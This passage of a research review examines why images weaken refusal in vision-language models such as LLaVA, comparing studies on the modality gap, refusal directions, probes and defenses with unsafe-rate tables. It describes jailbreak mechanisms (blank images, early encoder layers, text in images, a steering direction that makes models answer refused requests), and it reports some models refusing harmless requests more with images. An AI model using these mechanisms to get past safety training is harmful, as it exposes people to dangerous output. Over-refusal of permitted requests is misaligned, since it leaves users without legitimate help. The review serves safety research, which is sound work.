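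It is unclear which reference matters for refusal. If the backbone detects harmful requests in its middle layers, visual tokens might be similar enough to text by then to leave refusal intact. But if detection depends on how the early layers process text, vectors unlike text embeddings could disrupt it. Krojer and colleagues did not study how a token's interpretation affects the model's behaviour, so their results don't show which of these happens.

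### Does a larger gap go with more unsafe answers?

Yang and colleagues compared MIR with the unsafe rate across several models. They used 750 harmful prompts from the HADES benchmark, each paired with a photograph on the same subject, and computed MIR from 100 of the pairs. Models with a higher MIR tended to give more unsafe answers. The correlation was 0.71 with MIR measured after instruction tuning and 0.78 with MIR measured after the caption stage. Both correlations use the finished model's unsafe rate, because a model with only caption training can't respond properly to requests.

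MIR after caption training also correlated at 0.93 with MIR after instruction tuning. The paper concludes that the gap arises during caption training and persists. Instruction tuning still lowered MIR in some models and raised it in others. The two 7B versions of LLaVA-1.5 start from the same caption-trained projector, with an MIR of 3.35. Full instruction tuning lowered this to 3.09, while LoRA tuning raised it to 3.81.

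The correlations of 0.71 and 0.78 are based on very few models. Yang and colleagues refer to five, name four, and list MIR values for six, one of which they trained with ReGap, their own method for narrowing the gap. A correlation has to exceed about 0.88 with five models, or about 0.81 with six, to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so neither is significant. The models also aren't independent, because two of the six share one caption-trained projector and two others share another, which leaves only four different MIR values after the first stage.

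The models also differ in ways other than the gap. Both 13B versions of LLaVA-1.5 have a lower MIR than both 7B versions, so a safer backbone could produce the same pattern. MIR is also sensitive to vector length, so even a reliable correlation wouldn't show whether the length or the direction of visual tokens matters. Experiments that change the input to a single model avoid most of these problems.

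### Replacing visual tokens with the nearest words

Ding, Li and Zhang (2024), in *ETA*, suspected that visual tokens get past refusal because they can take any value, whereas safety training used only the fixed set of text token embeddings. To test this, they replaced each visual token with the text token embedding closest to it by cosine similarity, without changing the model's weights, so that the backbone received only vectors from its own vocabulary.

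They tested four models on the 265 harmful examples of the SPA-VL test set and on 100 random examples from the VLSafe dataset. The table gives the percentage of answers that a safety classifier judged unsafe before and after the replacement.

| Model | SPA-VL | VLSafe sample |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 46.04 → 39.25 | 78 → 40 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 40.75 → 24.91 | 61 → 41 |
| InternVL-Chat-1.0-7B | 46.79 → 35.09 | 77 → 47 |
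| InternLM-XComposer-2.5-7B | 27.55 → 21.51 | 15 → 7 |

Ding and colleagues highlight a 7% reduction, the first SPA-VL result. The rate of unsafe answers fell by 6.8 percentage points, or 15% of the original rate, which means 18 fewer unsafe answers out of 265. This is one of the smaller effects in the table. The others range from 6 to 38 points, and all eight are reductions.

They regard this as direct evidence that outlying visual tokens cause the unsafe answers. However, the replacement also destroys much of the image. EmbeddingLens, which uses the same nearest-word comparison, found a related word for only about a third of visual tokens. If a request depends on a picture the model can no longer recognise, the model may give a vague answer, which the classifier would count as safe. The unsafe rate would then fall even if the model refused no more often than before. The published comparison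 includes only unsafe rates and no measure of how well the models still understood the images.

The replacement can also add information that affects refusal. Ding and colleagues show examples in which offensive images turned into harmful words. A model might refuse because these words are now in its input. That would be better recognition of harmful content, and it would not explain why a blank image weakens refusal.

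Replacing each visual token with its nearest word embedding changes the vector's length and direction together, so it can't show which of them matters. Shortening each visual token to the length of a text embedding while keeping its direction could isolate the effect of length. A separate control could replace the visual tokens with random token embeddings, which would remove the image content but still give the backbone familiar vectors.

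LLaVA-1.5-7B still answered 39% of the SPA-VL requests harmfully when every input vector came from its vocabulary. These remaining failures could come from the strange order of the vectors, since hundreds of loosely related words in a row don't resemble normal text. They could also come from the changes that instruction tuning made to the backbone, or from requests that the original text model would have answered anyway.

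### Feeding the backbone from earlier encoder layers

The opposite experiment makes the input less familiar. LLaVA-1.5 normally takes its image vectors from the encoder's second-to-last layer, and its projector learned to convert that layer's output. In *Layer-wise Alignment*, Bachu, Shayegani and colleagues (2025) instead passed vectors from earlier layers through the same projector, which is possible because every encoder layer produces vectors of the same size. They paired harmless images with harmful requests and left the backbone's weights unchanged.

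The tests used three sets of image and request pairs. One combined 10 requests with 10 images, another came from a published collection of attacks, and the third paired requests from the benchmark AdvBench with ordinary photographs. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, labelled the answers safe or unsafe. The first number in each cell is the average unsafe rate over a group of encoder layers, in percent. The second is the rate after the proposed remedy.

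| Test set | Layers 1–8 | Layers 9–16 | Layers 17–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests × 10 images | 75.4 → 45.2 | 70.0 → 47.5 | 48.5 → 21.3 |
| Attack collection | 53.8 → 18.4 | 49.3 → 9.6 | 48.6 → 3.5 |
| AdvBench with photographs | 83.3 → 67.9 | 53.5 → 37.8 | 51.2 → 21.6 |

Before the remedy, the unsafe rate was highest with the earliest layers in all three sets, though the difference was only 5 points in the attack collection. Bachu and colleagues attribute this to unfamiliar input. The experiment shows that input the model never trained on can weaken refusal, but they did not measure how far the projected vectors lay from text, so it does not show whether the effect grows with distance.

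Early encoder layers carry much less usable information about the image. On ordinary questions about pictures, the model's accuracy was 74% with the late layers, 47% with the middle ones and 25% with the early ones. Losing image content therefore went together with more unsafe answers here, but with fewer in the nearest-word experiment, where the replacement vectors came from the vocabulary. This suggests that the kind of vector matters, but the comparison is loose because the whole harmful request was in the text here, so a model could answer it without understanding the image.

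The unsafe rates may also overstate how harmful the early-layer answers are. A separate model trained to predict human preferences gave early-layer answers better scores than late-layer ones in all three sets. Bachu and colleagues give an example in which the model, asked how to make a bomb, only replied that it could make one. The model had failed to refuse, and Llama Guard flagged the reply as unsafe, but it contained no instructions.

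The exact rates may be unreliable, since an earlier version of the study reported lower ones. *Unfair Alignment* (Bachu, Shayegani and colleagues, 2024) used a similar set of 100 pairs and reported averages of 50.0%, 46.6% and 21.4% for the same three groups of layers in LLaVA-1.5. These are 23 to 27 points below the later figures, though the order is the same. The earlier version also reported results for Llama 3.2, whose safety training included images. Its averages were 13.7% for the early layers, 0.4% for the middle ones and 1.3% for the late ones. The middle layers were just as unfamiliar to that model as inputs, yet it almost never answered harmfully. Unfamiliar inputs evidently don't always undo refusal, at least after safety training that covers images.

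The proposed remedy, called L-PPO, applies reinforcement learning to the inputs that caused the failure:

1. The encoder processes a harmless image, and the projector receives the output of a chosen layer $l$ in place of the usual one.
2. The backbone answers a harmful request that accompanies the image.
3. A reward model trained on human preferences scores the answer $y$ to the request $x_t$. The procedure subtracts a penalty if the backbone has drifted from its original behaviour:

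$$R=r(x_t,y)-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{SFT}}\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the backbone being trained, $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is a copy of it from before this training, $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much their answers differ, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty.

4. The procedure updates the backbone to make well-scored answers more likely, with a limit on the size of each update.

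The remedy lowered the unsafe rate in every setting in the table, and average accuracy on ordinary image questions fell only from 48.7% to 48.2%. But with the early layers, the model still answered 68% of the AdvBench requests harmfully. The encoder and projector stayed frozen, so the backbone learned to refuse more often even though the visual tokens were as far from text as before.

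## How an image moves the model's internal state

The last position of the prompt holds text, so an image can change the hidden state there only through attention to the image positions. This change, $\delta$, is called the modality-induced shift. It could fade within a few layers, or last to the final layer without affecting refusal.

### Five versions of each request

Liu and colleagues, who proposed the leading explanation, gave three models the same harmful requests in five versions: with the original image, with a blank image, with the original image disrupted by random noise, with a caption in place of the image, and as text alone. The models were ShareGPT4V and both sizes of LLaVA-1.5, all of which join a CLIP encoder to a Vicuna backbone.

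The requests came from two datasets. VLSafe has 1,110 harmful requests, each with a harmless image that the model doesn't need in order to answer. JailbreakLLMs contains prompts that people wrote to get around safety training and shared on sites such as Reddit and Discord. Liu and colleagues used 330 of these and paired each with a photograph. The table gives the unsafe rates in percent.

| Dataset and model | Original image | Blank image | Noisy image | Caption | Text alone |
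|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLSafe, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 61.53 | 56.87 | 57.21 | 5.52 | 1.91 |
| VLSafe, LLaVA-1.5-13B | 31.80 | 38.51 | 32.88 | 1.25 | 0.68 |
| VLSafe, ShareGPT4V | 57.09 | 52.36 | 55.29 | 5.32 | 4.13 |
| JailbreakLLMs, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 21.52 | 23.94 | 25.76 | 4.85 | 12.73 |
| JailbreakLLMs, LLaVA-1.5-13B | 12.42 | 16.29 | 14.77 | 1.82 | 3.03 |
| JailbreakLLMs, ShareGPT4V | 19.32 | 23.86 | 24.24 | 8.33 | 10.23 |

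On VLSafe, a blank image raised the unsafe rate of LLaVA-1.5-7B by 55 percentage points over text alone, 92% of the rise caused by the original image. Describing the image in words raised it by less than 4 points. So the effect comes almost entirely from having an image in the input rather than from what the image shows. Each model had the same weights in all five versions, so a change in weights can't explain the differences.

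The gap is much smaller on JailbreakLLMs. The original images raised the unsafe rate by about 9 points in all three models, and blank images raised it by 11 to 14. The rate never went above 26%, so it had plenty of room to rise further, even though people wrote these prompts to defeat refusal without any image. Liu and colleagues don't explain the difference. One possibility is that jailbreak prompts tend to be long, so the image makes up a smaller share of what the last position can attend to.

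The size of the effect varies between datasets even for a single model. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a blank image raised the rate for LLaVA-1.5-7B by about 28 points on the HADES benchmark.

### A blank image can also make a model refuse more

These three models all have a Vicuna backbone. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of models, including commercial ones. They sent each model 100 harmful requests with and without a blank white image, keeping the text identical.

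| Model | Unsafe rate, text alone | Unsafe rate, blank image |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 37% | 76% |
| Pixtral-12B | 48% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4% | 7% |
| InternVL3-8B | 5% | 2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14% | 13% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11% | 5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18% | 0% |

LLaVA showed a clear effect, with its answers to 39 requests changing from safe to harmful and none changing from harmful to safe. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the opposite effect, with its answers to 18 requests becoming safe and none becoming harmful. Several of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

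Qwen3-VL-8B gave almost no harmful answers to begin with, so its unsafe rate could hardly fall. But the blank image made it more cautious. It refused 82% of harmless requests that sound alarming, up from 53%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 63% of such requests, up from 12%.

Input length doesn't explain this. When Zhang and colleagues added about 2,300 tokens of neutral filler text to the requests, Qwen3-VL-8B refused 54% of the harmless ones, the same share as without the filler. A blank image that took up about the same number of tokens raised refusals to 86%.

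Just mentioning an attachment had a similar effect on one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. It refused 24% of the harmless requests when a system message told it to respond to the text, and 40% when the message also described any attached file as a placeholder, although there was no file. Perhaps some models have learned to associate attachments with risky requests, in which case their extra caution may have little to do with where visual tokens lie.

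An image therefore doesn't weaken refusal in every vision-language model. The leading explanation could still be right for models such as LLaVA and Pixtral, whose safety training Zhang and colleagues consider weak. Their experiment measured only answers, and most measurements of hidden states come from LLaVA and similar models.

### What separate clusters show

Liu and colleagues looked for the shift with principal component analysis (PCA), which can reduce the thousands of numbers in a hidden state to two. PCA finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the perpendicular direction that captures the most remaining variation. Plotting the points along these two directions makes large differences visible. Liu and colleagues plotted the top-layer hidden states for all five versions of the requests together.

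Requests with an image, even a blank or noisy one, formed separate clusters from text-only requests. Requests with captions clustered with the text-only ones. The pattern appeared in all three models and both datasets, though more clearly on VLSafe. The clusters were in the top layer, where the model computes the first token of its answer, which is good evidence that the displacement persists.

The plots can't show that images move hidden states out of the region where refusal works, though Liu and colleagues also see the clusters as support for this view. PCA picks up variation of any kind and doesn't take into account which requests the model refused. A model that can answer questions about images must have different internal states with and without an image, so even a model that refused perfectly would probably produce separate clusters. French and English versions of the same requests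 might also form separate clusters. The plots show only two of the 4,096 dimensions in the 7B models, and refusal might depend mostly on the others.

When Liu and colleagues moved the hidden states back towards the text cluster, the rate of unsafe responses fell sharply. Some part of the shift that images cause therefore seems to matter for refusal, but because they moved the whole state, the result can't show which part.

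### Splitting the shift into two parts

With $\hat r$ as the refusal direction, scaled to length 1, any shift splits into a part along $\hat r$ and a part $\delta_\perp$ at right angles to it:

$$\delta=(\hat r\cdot\delta)\,\hat r+\delta_\perp,\qquad \lVert\delta\rVert^2=(\hat r\cdot\delta)^2+\lVert\delta_\perp\rVert^2$$

Suppose hidden states have only two dimensions and the refusal direction is $(1,0)$, so the first number measures how strongly the state points towards refusal. The model refuses if this number is above 2. A harmful request sent as text produces the state $(3,1)$, and the model refuses. With an image, the same request produces $(1,5)$. The shift is

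$$\delta=(1,5)-(3,1)=(-2,4),\qquad \lVert\delta\rVert=\sqrt{4+16}\approx4.47$$

Only the $-2$ bears on refusal. It lowers the first number from 3 to 1, which is below the threshold, so the model answers. The 4 accounts for most of the distance but has no effect on the decision. It might represent what the image shows. Other shifts give different results:

| Text state | Image state | Length of shift | Refusal component | Response with image |
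|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | (1, 5) | 4.47 | 3 → 1 | Answers |
| (3, 1) | (3, 9) | 8 | 3 → 3 | Refuses |
| (3, 1) | (1.5, 1) | 1.5 | 3 → 1.5 | Answers |
| (5, 1) | (3, 5) | 4.47 | 5 → 3 | Refuses |

The model still refuses after the longest shift in the table but not after the shortest, so refusal has to be measured separately from distance from the text region. The last row has the same shift as the first but starts from a stronger refusal, which remains after the shift. An image might therefore undo refusal more easily in a model with weak safety training.

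Real models have no sharp threshold, and more than one direction can control refusal. Still, the split implies that $\hat r\cdot\delta$ should be positive for models that become more cautious with an image. Researchers could check this directly in Qwen3-VL-8B, because its weights are public.

### Shifts towards "safe"

In *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025) measured both parts of the shift in two open vision-language models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B. They collected harmful and harmless requests with related images, then made a text version of each by replacing the image with a caption. The two versions have roughly the same content, so the shift between them should mostly reflect the change from text to image.

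Zou and colleagues first trained a probe for each layer to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Probes trained and tested on the text versions of the requests were right about 90% of the time in the middle layers. Probes trained and tested on the image versions reached only about 65%, which Zou and colleagues describe as barely better than guessing.

They then applied the text-trained probes to the image versions. The probes classified about 95% of the harmless requests as safe, but also about 70% of the harmful ones. The probes still flagged harmful requests roughly six times as often as harmless ones (30% against 5%), so part of the difference between the two remained.

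Images must make harmful and harmless requests harder to tell apart, not just move every hidden state the same distance towards "safe". A uniform shift would explain why text-trained probes misjudged the image versions, but probes trained on those versions would then have learned a new threshold and regained their accuracy, which they didn't.

The captions may account for some of the drop from 90% to 65%. The captioning model was told to describe the image "based on the request", so a caption might state the harmful element more plainly than the image shows it. Wei and colleagues also dispute that the model misses the harm at all, partly because the harmful part of such requests is often in the image rather than the text.

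To find the direction of the shift, Zou and colleagues subtracted the average hidden state of the harmful text requests from that of the harmless ones. The result is the refusal direction with its sign reversed, so it points towards "safe". They compared it with the average shift in several sets of harmful requests:

- For requests that the model answered harmfully when they came with an image, the shift had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with the "safe" direction.
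- For those that it did not answer harmfully, the similarity was below 0.2.
- With blank images the similarity was also positive, so at least part of the movement doesn't depend on what an image shows.

The square of a cosine similarity gives the share of a shift's squared length that lies along the direction. At 0.7 this is about half, which is very high in a space of thousands of dimensions, and at 0.2 it is 4%. Both values come from averaging over many requests, which cancels out the differences between requests, so the similarity for a single request is probably lower.

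Zou and colleagues describe a clear positive correlation between this similarity and the unsafe rate. The correlation is weaker evidence of a causal role than it sounds because it rests on four sets of requests. Two have unsafe rates of 100% and 0% because Zou and colleagues sorted them by outcome, and a third contains both. The model also computes the start of its answer from the last hidden state, so answered requests should lie further from refusal than refused ones, whatever the cause. Removing only the "safe" component of the shift lowers the unsafe rate, which is better evidence of a causal role.

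Text can move the hidden state in the opposite direction. The AdaShield defence adds a written instruction to examine the image and request carefully before responding. Zou and colleagues found that this instruction moved hidden states away from "safe" in most layers. It did so for harmless requests as well as harmful ones, which may explain why such defences make models refuse harmless requests.

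The unsafe rates in the same study fit the account less well. On MM-SafetyBench, a benchmark with 13 categories of sensitive or prohibited requests, LLaVA-1.5-7B had an average unsafe rate of 49.2% with text alone. The rate was slightly lower with computer-generated pictures, at 45.4%, and rose only when the images contained written words, to 69.3%. The effect of the pictures also varied widely by category, with the rate rising from 10.2% to 25.1% for illegal activity but falling from 59.6% to 18.8% for malware.

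If every image moved the model towards "safe" and this were the main influence on refusal, adding images should have raised the rate of harmful answers more consistently. But the benchmark's image versions can also reword the request, for example from "How to make a bomb?" to "How to make this product?". A model might give a harmless answer because it didn't recognise what the picture showed. Zou and colleagues counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as harmful, which probably inflates all these rates.

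### A bias shared by harmful and harmless requests

Harmless requests undergo a shift too, and it may make the model worse at ordinary tasks. Han, Seol and colleagues (2026), in *Two Birds, One Projection*, compared the shifts for harmful and harmless requests in LLaVA-1.6-7B:

1. They took 1,260 requests from safety benchmarks such as MM-SafetyBench and 1,260 from tests of general ability such as MME, which asks yes-or-no questions about images.
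2. For each request, they measured how a blank image changed the hidden state in the final layer.
3. They extracted the main direction of these changes for each set, using singular value decomposition, a method closely related to PCA.

The two directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.6, and the values for two other models were 0.62 and 0.60. A similarity of 0.6 corresponds to an angle of 53 degrees, so the directions are clearly related but far from identical.

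Han and colleagues then pushed the hidden states of ordinary image inputs further along each direction. Pushing along either direction made the model worse at refusing harmful requests and at answering questions about images. On harmful requests, the model tended to skip its usual "I'm sorry" and start giving step-by-step instructions. On yes-or-no questions, it increasingly answered "No" whatever the image showed. When the right answer was "Yes", the share of "No" answers rose from 15% to as much as 100% under the strongest push.

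Random noise of the same size did much less damage, so the effect isn't just from disturbing the hidden state. But noise is spread over thousands of dimensions, most of which may hardly affect the output. A fairer comparison would be a push along another direction in which hidden states vary a lot, but which is unrelated to images.

In Han and colleagues' study, the shifts vary along many directions. The 16 most important account for 85% of the variation, and it takes 64 to reach 93%. These results make the study's claim that the shared direction is a common cause of unsafe answers and poor performance look too simple.

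The shared part also seems to contain little of what weakens refusal. Han and colleagues removed 32 directions from the hidden states and compared directions estimated from different requests.

| Source of the removed directions | Unsafe rate on MM-SafetyBench | MME score |
|---|---|---|
| None removed | 38.56% | 1,686.7 |
| Harmless requests (MME) | 36.54% | 1,740.1 |
| Harmful requests (MM-SafetyBench) | 7.10% | 1,776.5 |
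| Both | 5.09% | 1,870.2 |

Directions from harmful requests improved both the MME score and the unsafe rate. Directions from harmless requests also improved the MME score but lowered the unsafe rate by only 2 points. If a single shared direction caused most of the unsafe answers, harmless requests should have been enough to find it.

A possible reason is that the hidden state of a harmless request already has a low refusal component when the request is text alone. Adding a blank image may barely change that component, so the measured shift would include little change in refusal. In that case, the image would interfere with the process that raises the component when a request is harmful, rather than subtract a fixed amount from the component of every request as in the two-dimensional example.

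## Whether the model misses the harm or fails to refuse

An image could interfere with refusal at two points. The model might fail to represent the request as harmful, so that nothing triggers a refusal, or it might represent the harm correctly and still not refuse. Zou and colleagues favour the first explanation. Wei and colleagues, who call the first "safety perception failure", argue for the second, which they call "recognize-but-fail-to-refuse".

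A model can detect harm and still fail to refuse only if harmfulness and refusal are separate inside it, and there is good evidence that they are. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports that a multilingual language model detected harm in its middle layers, while the change in hidden state that accompanied refusal was largest in the late layers. This change had a cosine similarity of at most 0.10 with the harm direction at every layer. In *SafeDepth* (2026), a probe detected danger at layer 20 for 62 of 200 harmful prompts that the model then answered harmfully.

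Write $u$ for a direction that represents harmfulness and $\hat r$ for the refusal direction. For a harmful request that the model refuses as text but answers with an image, the readings predict:

| Input | Harmfulness $u\cdot h$ | Refusal $\hat r\cdot h$ |
|---|---|---|
| Text alone | High | High |
| With image, first reading | Low | Low |
| With image, second reading | High | Low |

Both predict the same answer and the same fall in the refusal component, so only a measurement of harmfulness can tell them apart.

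### Moving the harm from the text into the image

Wei and colleagues object that the evidence for the first reading comes from requests whose harmful part is only in the image. Researchers typically make these by taking an openly harmful request, such as one for help with hacking, replacing the harmful words with "this activity", and adding a picture of hacking. This changes the wording as well as adding an image, so either change could cause a harmful answer. Some harms, such as fraud and privacy violations, are also harder to show in a picture than a bomb or a fight, so the model may not know what the user is asking for.

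*MMJailBench* (2026) similarly criticises existing benchmarks for mixing several factors in their fixed test cases. It varies the harmful intent, the framing of the request, the content of the image and where the instruction appears.

The wording problem is less serious for Zou and colleagues' probes than for their unsafe rates, because the probes compared an image with a caption of it and kept the request the same. The other problem affects the probes too. If a picture doesn't show that a request is about fraud, a probe on the image version can't detect the harm, however well the model recognises harm in general.

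### Openly harmful requests with an image

To avoid both problems, Wei and colleagues kept the harmful words in the text. They used 750 requests from HADES and 1,680 from MM-SafetyBench, and paired each with three images: a computer-generated picture on the subject, an image of harmful keywords, and a combination of the two. This gave 7,290 harmful inputs. For comparison, they took 3,000 harmless examples from LLaVA's instruction-tuning data.

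They ran these through LLaVA-1.5-7B, ShareGPT4V-7B and InternVL-Chat-19B, and sorted the harmful requests by whether the model refused or answered. LLaVA answered between 74% and 85% of them harmfully, depending on the dataset and the type of image. The hidden states and answers showed three things:

- In a PCA plot of LLaVA's layer 19, the first direction separated harmless requests from harmful ones. The second separated refused requests from answered ones.
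- Probes trained to sort hidden states into harmless, refused and answered had near-perfect F1 scores in the middle and deep layers. The F1 score is $2PR/(P+R)$, where $P$ is the share of a probe's positive labels that are right and $R$ is the share of true cases that it finds.
- Many harmful answers contained warnings, for example that the activity was illegal or unethical.

Wei and colleagues conclude that the model is in a distinct "jailbreak state" when it answers the harmful requests. In this state it detects the harm, as it does when it refuses, but nothing triggers the refusal.

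### The jailbreak direction

They then define a direction that leads from refusal to this state. Let $\mu_{\text{jail}}^l$ be the mean hidden state of the answered harmful requests at layer $l$, and $\mu_{\text{ref}}^l$ that of the refused ones. The jailbreak direction is

$$d^l=\frac{\mu_{\text{jail}}^l-\mu_{\text{ref}}^l}{\lVert\mu_{\text{jail}}^l-\mu_{\text{ref}}^l\rVert}$$

and the jailbreak-related part of the shift $\delta^l$ that an image causes is its projection onto this direction:

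$$s^l=\delta^l\cdot d^l$$

Dividing $s^l$ by the length of $\delta^l$ gives the cosine similarity between the shift and the direction.

A refusal direction computed from harmful and harmless requests reflects both how harmful the requests are and whether the model refuses them. Here both groups consist of harmful requests, so the direction should mostly reflect whether the model refuses. It may still partly reflect harmfulness, since the requests a model answers are probably milder on average than those it refuses.

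In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the similarity tended to be above 0.3 for answered harmful requests and below 0.1 for harmless ones. A similarity of 0.3 corresponds to 9% of the squared length of the shift, so most of the shift an image causes lies in other directions.

The projection grew when the picture showed the harm more clearly. Wei and colleagues added varying amounts of noise to pictures, and the clearer ones produced both a larger projection and a higher unsafe rate. They also ranked five pictures for each request by how closely they matched the text, and closer matches had the same effect. These results fit poorly with the idea that the model misses the harm, because a clearer picture should make the harm easier to notice and so make refusal more likely.

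The direction also affects behaviour. When Wei and colleagues added it to the hidden states of requests that LLaVA had refused, the model gave harmful answers to 68% to 80% of them, depending on the strength. Random directions of the same size led to harmful answers for at most 1.6%. Removing the projection lowers the unsafe rate, which is the basis of their defence, JRS-Rem.

These interventions are good evidence that the direction controls refusal, but they don't favour either reading. Pushing a hidden state along $d$ could make the model treat the request as harmless, or it could suppress the refusal of a request that the model still represents as harmful. Running a harmfulness probe in later layers after the push could show which happens.

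### What the sorted samples and warnings can show

Some of the separation comes from sorting the hidden states by response, because a state that leads to "I'm sorry" has to differ from one that leads to a list of steps. A probe in the deep layers would find this difference whether or not the model had recognised any harm. Near-perfect scores in the middle layers are more informative because they suggest that the response is largely settled well before the output, but they still don't show whether the model recognised the harm.

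Comparing answered harmful requests with harmless requests avoids this problem, since the model answers both. If the image made harmful requests look harmless to the model, the hidden states of the two groups should overlap. Wei and colleagues found that they don't, which is their best evidence that the model recognises the harm.

The two groups come from different datasets. The harmful requests came with generated pictures and images of keywords, while the harmless ones were mostly about ordinary photographs and came from data used to train LLaVA. A probe could therefore tell them apart by the style of the image or the phrasing of the request. A better comparison would pair the same kinds of image with harmless requests that contain alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a computer process.

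Even a probe that passed this test would show only that the hidden state contains information about harm. An openly harmful request names the harmful activity, so traces of those words may well remain in the hidden state, but later layers might not use them. Whether that counts as recognising the harm is partly a matter of definition, but a model that has the information and doesn't use it fails in a different way from one that has lost it.

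The warnings are weaker evidence because of their timing. In an example from Wei and colleagues, the model gives a full list of steps and only then adds that the activity is illegal. By then its harmful answer is part of its input, so it could have first recognised the harm by reading that answer. A warning in the first sentence would be better evidence that the model recognised the harm before answering.

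The count of warnings may also be too high, because it relies on a list of phrases that includes "please note that" and "it is essential to" as well as "illegal" and "unethical". In the printed example, "it is essential to" introduces advice on avoiding detection rather than a warning. Counting the same phrases in answers to harmless requests would show how often they appear as stock phrases.

Researchers could measure harmfulness directly, before and during the answer, instead of relying on warnings. *HARC* (2026) describes a way to do this in text models. It extends earlier work, which measured harmfulness at the end of the user's request and refusal at the end of the full prompt, by adding directions for both at the tokens of the answer. Applying this method to a harmful request with an image could show whether the model represented the harm before it began to answer.

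### Refusal signals in later layers

Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *HiddenDetect*, looked at when a refusal signal appears. They listed words that a model tends to produce when it refuses, and built a vector $r$ with a 1 for each listed word and a 0 for every other vocabulary item. At each layer they converted the last hidden state into scores $z^l$ for all vocabulary items, as LogitLens does, and measured

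$$F_l=\frac{z^l\cdot r}{\lVert z^l\rVert\,\lVert r\rVert}$$

A high $F_l$ means that the hidden state at layer $l$ already points towards the listed words.

Jiang and colleagues compared direct harmful requests with indirect ones, which express the same intention less obviously. The signal for indirect requests was weaker in the early and middle layers and peaked closer to the output. It peaked even later with a computer-generated image. Attacks succeeded more often when the peak was late. They suggest that the model needs extra layers to process the combined meaning of the image and the text, which leaves fewer layers for refusal.

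However, direct requests kept a strong signal across the layers even with a related image, so an image alone didn't cause the delay. The delay appeared when requests were worded indirectly, and images added to it, so the same problem of changed wording arises here.

It is also unclear whether a strong signal means that the model has recognised harm, that it is about to refuse, or both. The word list includes "sorry" and "unfortunately", which are typical of refusals, but also "illegal", "dangerous" and "criminal", which describe harm. A late peak may be normal, since *Decided Upstream, Written Late* suggests that models usually produce refusals in the late layers.

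The results for direct requests count against the explanation that the model misses the harm, because the image didn't hide the harm when the text stated it. The results for indirect requests are closer to a weaker version of that explanation, in which the model recognises the harm late and only faintly. Even a faint signal can be useful for detection. A detector that combined the signal from several layers of LLaVA-1.6-7B had a 0.997 probability of scoring a randomly chosen unsafe input from MM-SafetyBench above a randomly chosen safe one. The safe inputs came from another dataset, MM-Vet, which probably made the task easier.

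### Visual tokens and words for harm

The most direct support for the first reading comes from measurements at the image positions. In *Risk Awareness Injection*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the cosine similarity between the visual tokens at each layer of Qwen2-VL and the token embeddings of words for harm, such as "violence", "fraud" and "weapons". The inputs came from MM-SafetyBench and from FigStep, a set of attacks that put the harmful request into the image as text.

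Visual tokens were less similar to the harm words in successful attacks than in failed ones. The difference was small in the first layers and grew with depth, becoming clearest at the last layer. Wang and colleagues call this "risk signal dilution". In their account, the backbone can identify dangerous words, but the harmful content of the image doesn't reach it in a form close enough to those words.

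Their measurement has an advantage over Wei and colleagues' probes because they take it at the image positions, while the model computes its answer from the last position. The difference between successful and failed attacks is therefore less likely to reflect only the model's decision to answer.

Wang and colleagues blame the projector, but a fault there should be visible in the first layers, where they found little difference. They also compared deep-layer vectors with input token embeddings. Krojer and colleagues found that even ordinary text tokens soon lose most of their similarity to their own embeddings, so low similarity in a deep layer doesn't mean the content is gone.

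The attacks that succeeded may also have used different kinds of image from those that failed. A photograph of a gun should be closer to "weapons" than a photograph of a contract is to "fraud". If attacks involving abstract harms succeed more often, the measurement would partly reflect how hard those harms are to depict, so Wei and colleagues' objection would apply here too.

Adding the embeddings of harm words to the most similar visual tokens lowered Qwen2-VL's unsafe rate on six categories of MM-SafetyBench from 49.4% to 4.7%. We would expect this if the model had been missing the harm, but a stronger harm signal might also make a model refuse when it had already recognised the harm.

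### Different inputs may fail in different ways

In *V-DEAL*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) measured recognition of harm separately from refusal in six models that accept video. They paired harmful videos with either openly harmful questions or harmless-sounding ones on the same subject, and also tested the harmful questions without video. They asked the models to identify the harmful intent in 300 of the videos. The table gives unsafe rates and, in the last column, the share of videos where the model's description at least partly matched the reference.

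| Model | Harmful text alone | Harmful text and video | Harmless text, harmful video | Intent recognised when asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 10.5% | 33.6% | 59.1% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 14.5% | 27.4% | 42.7% | 86% |
| InternVideo2.5-8B | 9.6% | 34.0% | 36.1% | 93% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 9.0% | 35.7% | 49.1% | 89% |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 24.7% | 20.2% | 47.8% | 96% |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 16.9% | 64.2% | 55.2% | 94% |

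All the models recognised harmful intent at high rates but still gave harmful answers. MiniCPM-V-4.5 identified the intent of 94% of the videos but gave harmful answers to 55% of the harmless-sounding questions about such videos. In all six models, a harmful video with a harmless question produced a lower refusal component than a harmful question alone. These results extend the second reading to cases where the harm is only in the video, which Wei and colleagues' separation tests didn't cover.

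But the models identified the harm in response to a different prompt. A model might recognise harm when asked about it, yet not represent it while answering an ordinary question. When Zhang, Fu and colleagues told the models to summarise the visual evidence before deciding how to respond, the average unsafe rate with harmless questions fell from 48.3% to 0.8%. The instruction may have helped the models act on harm they had already recognised, or it may have led them to recognise it.

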